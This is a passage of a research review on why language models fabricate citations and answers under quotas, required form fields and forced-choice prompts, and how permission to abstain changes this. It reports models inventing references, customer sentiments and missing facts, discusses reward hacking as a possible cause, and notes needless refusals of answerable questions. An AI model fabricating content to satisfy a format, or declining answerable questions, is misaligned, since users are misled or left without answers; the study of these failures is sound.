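| OLMo 2 13B | 5% to 76% | 3% to 49% | 62% to 64% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21% to 80% | 9% to 53% | 44% to 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 19% to 84% | 9% to 41% | 48% to 48% |

The models cited far more often after post-training. In two of the three model families, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fake citation as before. Only the smallest model became clearly less reliable when it cited.

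Naboulsi wanted to find out whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a stand-in for quality while quality itself gets worse. A grader who likes to see sources but never looks them up would reward a fake as much as a real one. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply on obscure works, where a source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. However, the extra rise on obscure works was too small to distinguish from zero with twelve models, and slightly negative with fifteen. The twelve-model test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, compared with 83% for the fifteen-model test, so the larger test's failure to detect one is more informative.

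The timing doesn't favour rewards as the main cause either. Most of the increase was already present after training on worked examples, which involves no reward. Training on preferences added less, and the last stage added nothing measurable.

Naboulsi showed that a careless grader could make the problem worse. A program that judged answers only by surface features of their citations preferred finished models' answers to base models' answers in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. The program was therefore rewarding the number of citations, which is also what a quota specifies.

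The results could reflect that post-trained models follow instructions, even if training never rewarded fabrication. A model that cannot look anything up can only meet a request for two sources by inventing any it can't recall. This is a serious alternative to the reward-hacking explanation, but it poses much less of a problem for the claim that demand causes fabrication, because under either explanation the request led to the inventions.

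### When uncertainty was permitted

When one added sentence in the prompt permitted uncertainty, fabrication fell from 55.0% to 13.9% on non-existent works and from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure works. The effect was much larger for some models than others.

The sentence permitting uncertainty also led to fewer real references. The share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. Subtracting the answers with a fabrication leaves about 34% of answers to the plain prompt that cited something and contained no detected fake, compared with 21% when uncertainty was permitted. The figure was only 14% when the prompt asked for two citations, though an answer with two citations has to get both right.

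Naboulsi attached the permission to a plain question and never combined it with the quota. The experiment therefore doesn't show which instruction a model would follow if it were told to give two citations and also told that it may give fewer.

### How much weight the percentages can bear

This study tested open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. The absolute fabrication rates are also unreliable. A language model with web search judged whether most of the citations were fake, and it became stricter partway through. It marked 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and about half of the remaining 15,480, although the mix of citations had hardly changed.

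Most of Naboulsi's tests showed no sign that this shift affected some prompts more than others, except for the version that permitted uncertainty. Naboulsi was the only person who labelled citations by hand, and found that 12 of 60 citations that the judge had called fabricated were real. The large difference between the plain and quota versions would remain despite errors of this size, but a figure such as 73.7% could easily be off by several points.

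### Ten references on every topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, set a larger quota, asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The prompt also forbade commentary, questions and explanations, so a model that could produce only four real references could not indicate this without breaking the instructions.

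The models supplied 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested, or 97.7%. Most of the shortfall came from the smallest models, and the researchers report only one refusal. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 of its 240 references, but the checking tool could verify only 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors in its 236 references, and a "Smith" appeared under every topic.

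Accuracy depended on the size of the model and on how much scholars had published about the topic. Smith and colleagues gave each set of references a score from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant, and fitted this curve to 16 of the models:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of publications on the topic. The curve predicts that a model with 8 billion parameters will score about 0.25 on a topic with a million publications and 0.05 on one with a hundred. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the predictions are 0.81 and 0.40. The two variables explain about 60% of the variation. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the 38 models, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

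These results show that models fill quotas whether or not they have enough information to do so, but they can't show that the quota caused the inventions, because every request was for exactly ten references. Qwen3 8B might have invented the same proportion if asked for three. In that case, the larger quota would have increased the number of fake references without making each reference less reliable. Researchers could test this by asking for three, ten and twenty references on the same topics and comparing the first three entries of each list with the later ones.

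Later entries in a list may be worse because smaller models seem to remember only the most famous papers. The typical paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A list that goes beyond the famous papers would run out of reliable facts, as long biographies seem to.

One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the checking tool. The other four checked its results themselves. In 301 ratings, the tool never passed a fabricated reference as real, but it failed to confirm 17 real papers, so the true scores may be slightly higher.

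### A quota of one

Models can fabricate even when asked for a single reference. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages of medical writing and asked models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper in four indexes. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

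Only two of the 26 models declined more than 3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, because it declined in 52.1% of its responses. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated only 13.0% of the time. Opus named a real paper in about 38% of its responses, compared with at least 77% for Sonnet. Which model is better depends on whether the user will check the reference.

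References to real papers often contained errors, mostly in the list of authors. When the title and an identifier both matched the same real paper, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors only 51.7%. The wrong lists typically had the correct first author and invented co-authors. The prompt asked for complete details, so each reference was like a short form with a field for authors. The models could have written the first author's name followed by "et al.", which the researchers counted as correct, but many filled in the other names instead.

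### Citations that nobody requested

If demand causes fake citations, models should produce few when nobody asks for citations. Naser (2026) found this pattern in ten commercial models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. When asked for references, each model fabricated between 11.4% and 56.8% of its citations. When the models were asked the same questions without a request for references, Naser's program found no citations in 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that the prompt induces the fabrication.

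This is true in a limited sense, since a model that cites nothing can't cite a fake. But it doesn't show that asking for citations makes each one less reliable, because there were no unrequested citations to compare. The program also used stricter rules for the unprompted answers and would have missed a casual mention of a paper. Comparing two kinds of request is more useful. Every model fabricated more when asked for "recent and influential" work than when asked for "seminal and foundational" work, by 19 points overall. Both requests were for references, but the training text probably contained fewer mentions of the recent work.

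Models do cite sources without being asked when they answer other questions. In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 90 research-level mathematics problems each and counted the papers, books and other sources mentioned in their written reasoning. They compared four older models with newer ones from the same developers.

| Older and newer model | Sources mentioned per problem | Fake sources per problem | Fake share |
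|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4-Pro | 4.9 to 57.8 | 0.5 to 11.6 | 10.2% to 20.1% |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9 to 60.0 | 0.1 to 8.3 | 5.3% to 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 to 36.7 | 1.4 to 7.7 | 21.5% to 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 to 32.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 | 22.2% to 14.7% |

The newer models mentioned 5.6 times as many sources as the older ones and 5.0 times as many fake sources. In the smaller Qwen pair, the share of sources that were fake stayed flat, but the number of fakes per problem rose more than fivefold. In the larger pair, the share fell by a third, but the number still rose slightly. A developer could truthfully report that citations had become more reliable even though a reader of the full reasoning would see more fakes than before. These counts come from the reasoning, so someone who read only the final answer would see fewer.

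Son and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models to search the web and cite what they found, and that the habit persists when the models have no search tool. If so, the demand for citations comes from the training rather than the request, but they did not test this. In a separate trial with a Qwen3 model, they changed the prompt to require a real attempt at each problem and to ask the model to identify any steps it could not resolve. The share of responses with fake citations fell from 38% to 7%, even though the new prompt required more work. Asking for an attempt with the gaps marked seems much safer than leaving the model to support its answer with sources.

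### Lists with a minimum length

Software often sets quotas too. Companies use language models to extract information from emails, invoices and medical records, and usually ask for the result in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The request comes with a schema that specifies the fields, the type of value each one takes and sometimes the minimum length of a list.

In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested such minimums on 558 real documents whose items they had counted. They compared requests with and without a minimum of three or five items, using documents that contained fewer than the minimum. Among eight open models, the minimum raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. Raising it from three to five added another 0.6 entries per list on average. When a document already contained enough items, the minimum added nothing. Smith and colleagues'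 study lacked this comparison, which shows that models add entries to reach the stated number.

Most of the extra entries, however, were not invented. One email contained a single request, about how to allocate a colleague's time. When asked for at least three requests, Qwen3.5-9B listed the real one, then a sentence explaining that the figure would be a guess, then "Thanks, Alan". All three entries were quoted from the email, and the only error was labeling the last two as requests. A program that checks whether each entry appears in the document would accept them, as it would about half of the extra entries in the study.

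A model working from a document can fill a quota by misfiling real text from it, but a model working from memory has no such text and may fabricate items instead. Barali and Paudel describe an experiment by Ivgi and colleagues (2024), who asked models to recall 25 facts on subjects for which at most ten existed. The lists moved from correct facts to invented ones, and then to repetition.

Letting the models return fewer items than requested helped only partly. Telling them that fewer items were acceptable removed the average effect, but they then missed more of the real items. When software prevented the models from returning a list below the minimum, 90.1% of lists were padded. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced this to 51.0%.

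### Required fields, and a form with a missing value

The most direct comparison of required and optional fields comes from Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, who gave 13 models inputs that lacked the information requested. One was a customer-support ticket. It recorded a high priority and three previous contacts, but where the customer's words should have been, it said only that nobody had transcribed the call. The form had three fields, and these are the results for GPT-5.5 when all three were required:

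| Field | Kind of value | Invented in 20 trials | Truthful entry on a form with optional fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | One choice from a fixed list | 20 | "Insufficient evidence" |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 | Left empty |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 | Left empty |

GPT-5.5 typically recorded the customer as "frustrated". A person might guess the same from a fourth contact about a high-priority problem, but on the form the guess looks like an observation, and a program that tallied the field would count it as one. In the quote field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available. It could do so because that field took free text, whereas the sentiment had to come from a fixed list. When the form offered "insufficient evidence" and let the other fields stay empty, GPT-5.5 invented nothing in 20 trials. It also invented nothing when it answered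 in ordinary prose.

The three Claude models in the study never made up the customer's views. With the required form, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 explained in prose why they could not complete it. Opus 4.8 returned its own JSON object reporting insufficient data. These answers are honest, but software built for the original form would treat them as errors. When the transcript was included, all four models filled in every field correctly.

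Usman's larger test used social-media posts that showed thousands of likes but none of the replies, and asked what people were saying. These are the shares of answers that described a reaction anyway:

| Model | Prose | Form with optional fields | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused every time) |
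| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The GPT-5.5 results strongly support this, because the input and the question stayed the same. But most of the other models, Sonnet and seven of the nine open ones, already invented a reaction in at least 88% of their prose answers, so a required field could add little and can't have been the main reason. Sonnet also refused to invent one customer's words but readily invented a crowd's opinion, so a good result on one form does not guarantee a good result on another.

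Optional fields likewise helped only some models. GPT-5.5 used the option not to answer every time, but the open models mostly ignored it. Usman then ran five of the open models with software that restricts each output to what the schema permits, which included the value "insufficient evidence". In about 200 trials, none chose that value for the sentiment field or left the themes or the quoted reaction empty. An instruction not to infer sentiment also did not help four of six models once the fields were required, though this test had only ten trials per model.

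A form that accepts empty fields can also lead a model to leave out information that is in the source. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction, therefore counts hallucinations, where the model supplies a value that the source lacks, separately from omissions, where it misses one that the source contains. A single accuracy score would not show whether a model had reduced one kind of error by making more of the other.

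*Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a working form that guards against invention in two ways. The system extracts 53 kinds of information from case reports on sarcoma, a group of cancers. The model can enter "unknown" if a report doesn't give a number, or return an empty list if it mentions none of the listed categories. Any other answer must come with a passage that occurs in the report. This should catch a value with no source text behind it, but such a check would still accept "Thanks, Alan" in Barali and Paudel's email.

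When an answer fails validation, the sarcoma system sends it back with the error message. After three failed attempts, it leaves the item out and logs the failure. Retrying is reasonable here because the model can always correct its answer to "unknown" or an empty list. Retrying is risky when the form requires more items than the document contains. In Barali and Paudel's test, sending Qwen3.5-9B the bare error message raised the share of padded lists from 10.0% to 69.0%. The first answer had often been short and correct, but the error message required a longer one.

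## Requiring an answer: what models do with questions they cannot answer

A model that has to fill a list has some choice in what to include, but a direct question usually has one correct answer, and a model that lacks it can only decline or make something up. Answer-forcing prevents the model from declining, and sometimes also makes the correct answer unavailable.

### Four ways to force an answer

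A multiple-choice question can force an answer by offering only wrong options. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested models on such questions in arithmetic, specialist subjects and medicine. Post-trained models often picked a wrong option. Base models were better at refusing, and the larger ones refused more often. People who took a similar test also tended to follow the instruction to choose.

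A request for a best guess does the same thing in words. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) includes two prompts that show how small the change in wording can be. The first is an instruction to give a single entity, as concisely as possible. The second adds an instruction to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, and includes that phrase among its sample answers. "Always give your best guess" goes further than the first prompt because it also makes a wrong answer acceptable.

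A format can leave no room for a refusal, as when GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form and invented a customer's mood. Usman points out that tests of abstention let models answer in prose and never vary the format. The tests may therefore overstate how good models are at declining to answer when they run inside software.

A question with a false premise also forces an answer, though less openly, by treating something non-existent as real. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about invented terms and entities. Models often said correctly that a concept did not exist when asked whether it did, yet described the same concept when asked what it meant. A request for a precise detail isn't always riskier than a looser question. Models invented less when asked for a date or place than when asked about a word's origin or a concept's uses, and *PhantomBench* suggests that looser questions allow a wider range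 of plausible answers.

### The same questions with and without permission

The largest effect of permission to decline comes from a test that provides only weak evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave three older OpenAI models 100 questions adapted from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, with no source to answer from. Under ordinary instructions, the models declined none. When instructed to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined all 100 and GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 62. But the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even though models can answer many such questions correctly from memory. It also had no questions that the models were supposed to answer, so they may have declined simply because they were told to.

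In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two open reasoning models some questions that lacked a fact needed for the answer and others that were complete. The models answered with and without an instruction to check first that all the necessary information was there and to point out anything missing. Another language model read their written reasoning to see whether they had noticed the missing fact. The shares below are calculated from the paper's figures for the incomplete questions.

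| Model and request | Declined | Noticed the gap but answered | Answered with no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 14B, plain | 18.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| The same, told to check | 52.7% | 3.8% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking, plain | 21.1% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| The same, told to check | 65.8% | 7.0% | 27.2% |

The instruction roughly tripled how often the models declined to answer. Correct answers on the complete questions fell slightly, from 91.8% to 89.1% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 94.0% for Qwen. But the prompt also instructed the models to look for gaps and, if they found none, to answer in as few words as possible, so permission to decline can't alone explain the whole difference.

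Permission to decline can also lead a model to decline questions it could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which three models judged whether the conclusions of logic puzzles were true or false. Every puzzle had an answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions made little difference.

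Ling and colleagues then took the puzzles on which models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option, which is close to asking for a best guess. The models were right about 66% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models could have answered all along, but guessing alone would give 50%. If the models worked out some answers and guessed the rest, they worked out only about a third. Removing the option also tells the model that the conclusion must be either true or false. Forcing an answer here produced about two right answers for every wrong one, which may be acceptable in a quiz but not in a hospital.

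The models chose a meaningless third option, such as "Cerulean", nearly as often as they chose "Unknown". Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that models imitate the form of abstention without being uncertain. But one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty, which is a sensible way to read an unexplained third choice. Their better evidence comes from the models' written reasoning. According to a program that classified it, the reasoning had already reached the correct answer in 40.6% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown".

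### When the right option disappears

Permission to abstain does little if a model doesn't abstain when it should. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question had a right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one. A model that knew the subject should have abstained much more often in the second version.

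| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

The average increase was about five points, and only Fable's and Astra's increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models differed far more in how often they abstained overall than in how they responded to the missing answer.

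Ignorance doesn't fully explain this. According to the paper's accuracy figures, when the right answer was among the options, Astra chose it about 34% of the time and chose a wrong one only about 3% of the time. When the right answer was removed, it chose a wrong one 26% of the time. On balance, about two thirds of its correct answers became wrong answers and only a third became abstentions.

One explanation is that models compare the options and pick the most plausible, which works only if a correct one is among them. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes this. When the right options were removed from questions and GPT-4o was told it could reply "no answer", it did so for about 60% of them. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found that the performance of 28 models dropped by 30–50% when "none of the above" was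 the correct choice. The drop was 48.1% in business ethics but only 14.6% in mathematics, probably because a model that calculates an answer can check whether any option matches it.

Language models wrote and checked the Arctic questions, and no expert reviewed a sample, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible. "I abstain from answering" is also an odd way to report that every option is wrong.

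### Which questions models fail to decline

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled the broadest test of abstention, with 20 datasets, 20 models and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds. They define abstention generously. A model that corrects a false premise, asks for a missing detail or adds a clear caveat counts as abstaining. But a firm answer to an unanswerable question is not always an invention:

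| Kind of question | Example | What a firm answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | The outcome of a future event | An invention |
| False premise | Whether winged leopards outfly birds | An invention, or a careless "yes" |
| Missing context | A dose per kilogram for a dog of unstated weight | An invention, if the model supplies a weight |
| Unclear intent | A question that depends on an unnamed country | Possibly true of one country |
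| Subjective | A disputed moral choice | An opinion stated as fact |
| Out of date | A fact that changed after training | An old truth |

Models did well on questions whose answers are unknown, and some were nearly perfect on one set of these. They had trouble with every other kind of unanswerable question. They almost never abstained on a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient. A model can recognise a question about the future from its wording, but it has to detect that a patient's history is missing.

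Model size made almost no difference. Averaged over the datasets, Llama 3.1 8B abstained in 66% of the cases where it should have, and Llama 3.1 405B in 68%. Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Llama 3.3 70B scored 66%, but a version trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model scored 46%. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 71%, and its reasoning version, s1.1, scored 43%. Both reasoning versions were more accurate on answerable questions, by three and five points. When a mathematics problem lacked a number it needed, these models often made one up and used it to solve the problem.

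The test may have contributed to that drop. The researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" to make s1.1 stop reasoning and respond, and they used a similar string with the DeepSeek version. This is a mild form of answer-forcing that they didn't use with the ordinary models. It probably doesn't account for a drop of 20 to 28 points, but a fair comparison would have used the same words for both sets of models.

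Letting a model reason for longer has less consistent effects than training it to reason. When s1.1 was allowed more reasoning, it abstained about as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. For OpenAI's o1, abstention on science questions was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested a newer family, GPT-5.4, on 6,069 images, each paired with an instruction for a robot. More reasoning led to fewer abstentions, and model size again mattered little. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the leading models tested, abstaining 39.0% of the time.

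AbstentionBench classifies every question as answerable or unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) objects that this leaves out questions that have an answer the model can't produce, such as very hard mathematics problems. Many requests for obscure references are of this type, so a good score on AbstentionBench doesn't guarantee that a model will admit it can't recall a source. The scores also depend on a small language model's judgments, which matched human labels 88% of the time.

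### The decision inside the model

Before a model writes the first word of a reply, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Some tokens usually begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" or "Cannot", and nearly all the others begin an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, use the gap between the best token of each type as a measure of which way the model leans:

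margin = highest logit among answering tokens − highest logit among declining tokens

A positive margin means the best answering token is more likely than the best declining one. Each extra point multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7, so at a margin of 3 the answering token is about 20 times as likely. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model answered or declined in 97.6% of cases.

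The researchers studied ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families. They used three sets of questions, and half the questions in each set are answerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about matters such as unsolved problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that does not contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue are missing one of the documents needed to work it out.

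In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the unanswerable one had the lower margin about 81% of the time, so the models' internal activity carries information about whether a question has an answer. Even so, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model.

To find where the margin comes from, Nguyen and colleagues attached adjustable gates to selected components of each network: attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and the layers that process each position separately. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also applying a pressure that pushed all the gates open or all of them shut. They counted a component as part of the circuit if its gate resisted that pressure. The circuit made up a median of 5.2% of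 a model's components.

The parts of the network that favour answering tend to come earlier than the parts that favour declining. On unanswerable questions, the lean towards answering grew through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model finally answered or declined. It then dropped sharply if the model declined, but if the model answered, the drop came later and was too small to prevent an answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this late correction exists but is often too weak.

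Their interventions partly support this account, but also show that the circuit is more complicated than an early push and a weak late correction. Strengthening the declining components up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions with a positive margin from 29.6% to 19.7% on the test questions, but raised the share of answerable questions that the models leaned towards declining from 32.0% to 41.5%. Switching off the components labelled as favouring answering unexpectedly changed 31.7% of all decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. This is partly because the labels reflect whether a component adds more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not whether it pushes towards an answer.

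In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a different arrangement in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. Internal features that represent being unable to answer stay active unless the model recognises the name in the question, when other features suppress them. Fabrication can follow when the name is familiar but the fact is not, as with a question about a minor paper by a famous scientist. This could help to explain why a demand for two citations made answers on well-known works so much worse in Naboulsi's experiment. On this account, fabrications should cluster around famous names, whereas a correction that is generally too weak should produce them on any subject.

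### How much of the problem is failure to act

Both accounts suggest that models sometimes fabricate even though they contain a signal that they should decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) draws the same conclusion about reasoning models and unsolvable problems. If this is right, some fabrication can be prevented without teaching the model new facts.

The results from Gu and colleagues give a rough idea of how often models notice a gap and answer anyway. Under the plain request, the DeepSeek model answered 81.4% of the incomplete questions, and in about a third of those cases it had noted in its reasoning that something was missing. Qwen had done so in two fifths of the cases where it answered. The instruction to check worked mostly by getting models to act on the gaps they noticed, though they also noticed more gaps.

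However, doubt in a model's written reasoning is an imperfect sign that it can't answer a question, because models can also express doubt about questions they can answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed more uncertainty when reasoning than in their final answers. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the answers, it wrongly counted more replies to answerable questions as abstentions, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to second-guess itself.

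Nguyen and colleagues provide a stricter test. They trained a small separate network to predict from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. If the models contain a good signal that they don't use, this network should make far fewer mistakes than the margin does. The averages below are calculated from the accuracy and recall that the paper reports for each model.

| Questions | Unanswerable but answered, by margin | The same, by trained reader | Answerable but declined, by margin | The same, by trained reader |
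|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |

On KUQ, the reader eliminated most unsupported answers. On SQuAD 2.0 it hardly reduced them, and on MuSiQue it allowed more than twice as many, but with far fewer needless refusals. The claim that the model already contains the signal is therefore well supported for questions nobody can answer, but only weakly supported for questions where a document lacks the needed fact. Even the KUQ result could come partly from wording, since questions about unsolved problems and the future don't sound like ordinary factual questions.

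Overall, the models also erred in both directions. Judged by the margin, they leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions and towards declining 29% of answerable ones. A model that is poor at telling the two kinds of question apart would produce this pattern, but a general tendency to answer would not.

Some answers the study counts as failures are not fabrications either. In one of its two worked examples, the model was given a passage in which many of the Scottish Labour party's key figures lost their seats, and was asked whose key figures returned to parliament. It replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which corrects the premise and which AbstentionBench would probably count as an abstention. In the other example, the model agreed that data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis, which is vague but hardly invented.

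Models do not always show uncertainty when they fabricate. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that give wrong answers with high certainty even though they have the right information. One of its prompts was written in the voice of a child working on a school project. Permission to decline would be unlikely to help with these confident errors, because the model does not lack the information.

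The circuit study covers only small models, except for two with 27 and 35 billion parameters on which the researchers tried the trained reader. Its more important limitation for studying demand is that it doesn't test the same question under different degrees of pressure. A required field or a request for a best guess might strengthen the early lean towards answering, weaken the later correction, or rule out the declining tokens after the model has already leaned towards them. Measuring the margin on the same questions with and without a permitted way to decline would help separate these possibilities.

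## Wording a request so that the model can fall short: what works and what it costs

Suppose someone asks a model for an 800-word biography, with ten references, of the first lighthouse keeper on the small Baltic island, who appears in only two of the four published works about the place. The model can't honestly meet either the length target or the item quota. This version of the request leaves room to fall short:

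> Write a biography of the first keeper of this lighthouse, using only the attached documents. If they lack something a reader would expect, such as a date of birth, write "not found" and suggest where I could look. Write as much as the documents support and then stop. I have room for 800 words, but 200 would be fine. List up to ten references, copied from the documents or from database records you have opened. Two or none would be fine. After each sentence, quote the words that support it.

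Once the model has written a draft, the requester can also have it rate its claims, check them with separate questions, and remove the doubtful ones or make them less specific.

There is some evidence that the request matters more than the choice of model. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models the same programming requests, many of them about things that don't exist. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in whether a model fabricated, compared with 15% for differences between models. But the requests differed in subject as well as wording, so rewording alone would probably achieve less than the 34% suggests.

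### Permission to leave gaps

The sentence that allows "not found" costs almost nothing to add. In Naboulsi's experiment, a similar sentence cut fabrication about non-existent works by about three quarters. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* tested an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, using 50 questions in five groups of ten. These are the numbers of questions that GPT-4o mini answered:

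| Ten questions of each kind | Ordinary instructions | Told to abstain if evidence is insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied text contains the answer | 10 | 9 |
| No text, or text without the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Text on the right topic, but without the answer | 3 | 0 |
| Two sources contradict each other | 10 | 0 |
| No answer available, and the prompt demands a confident one | 5 | 0 |

The instruction also reduced GPT-4o's unsupported answers from 15 to zero, but it too needlessly declined one answerable question. GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors fell from 25 to 3. The last row of the table is the most relevant to demand, because its prompts demanded an answer but also permitted abstention. GPT-4o mini abstained every time on those prompts.

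However, the test was small. With one needless abstention in ten, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 45%, and with no failures in 40 questions, the true failure rate could be as high as 9%. The models are more than two years old, and the study tried only one wording. Also, ten of GPT-4o mini's 19 original errors were on questions with contradictory sources, where a model can err by repeating one source without inventing anything.

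The main drawback of giving a model permission to fall short is that it answers fewer questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge of entities drawn from a database of linked facts. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each got 38.8% right, but Llama fabricated 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. In this comparison, declining seems to have replaced fabrications rather than correct answers. But GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which makes a model much less useful. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines should also tell the user where to find the information, and the rewritten request asks for this. The model could invent these sources too, so the user should check them.

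If a model declines too often, the user can ask the declined questions again and require a best guess. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) tests models with this two-pass procedure and reports that most rarely refuse once the prompt tells them always to answer. The user should keep these guesses separate from the other answers.

A quick way to test the wording is to ask about one keeper whose life is well documented and another who never existed. If the model writes "not found" for the first, it is being too cautious. If it supplies a birth date for the second, permission to write "not found" isn't preventing fabrication. Stating the consequences of an error may also make a model more likely to abstain.

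### Limits instead of targets

"Up to ten" turns the quota into a limit. Barali and Paudel's results suggest that this should reduce padding but lose some real items. The model may still treat ten as a target, so the request includes a note that two references or none would be fine. If the model returns exactly ten anyway, the wording has probably failed.

The 800 words also become a maximum. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this should help on a narrow subject, although they didn't test a maximum. The drawback is that the length becomes unpredictable, which is a nuisance for an editor with a page to fill. A paragraph about lighthouses in general is a sign of failure, because it may be true but contains nothing about the keeper. If the keeper might not have existed, asking for "a few words" instead could make the model more likely to accept a false premise.

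### Supplying the sources

Permission and limits mostly help a model write less, but sources can help it write more without inventing. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues compared answers written with and without a document containing the necessary information. The documents improved the answers at every Qwen3 model size compared. With a little-known person's Wikipedia page in the prompt, the 4-billion-parameter version did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

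However, the score measured whether an answer contained enough correct information, so an answer could score well and still include invented details. The researchers also assumed that every document contained enough information to answer the question, which may not be true of the documents about a lighthouse keeper.

If the user has no documents, the model can search for them, but the kind of search matters. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), Szeider gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer-science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for full references. The model searched either the web or DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. With DBLP, it either wrote out the reference itself or had a program copy the record directly into a file.

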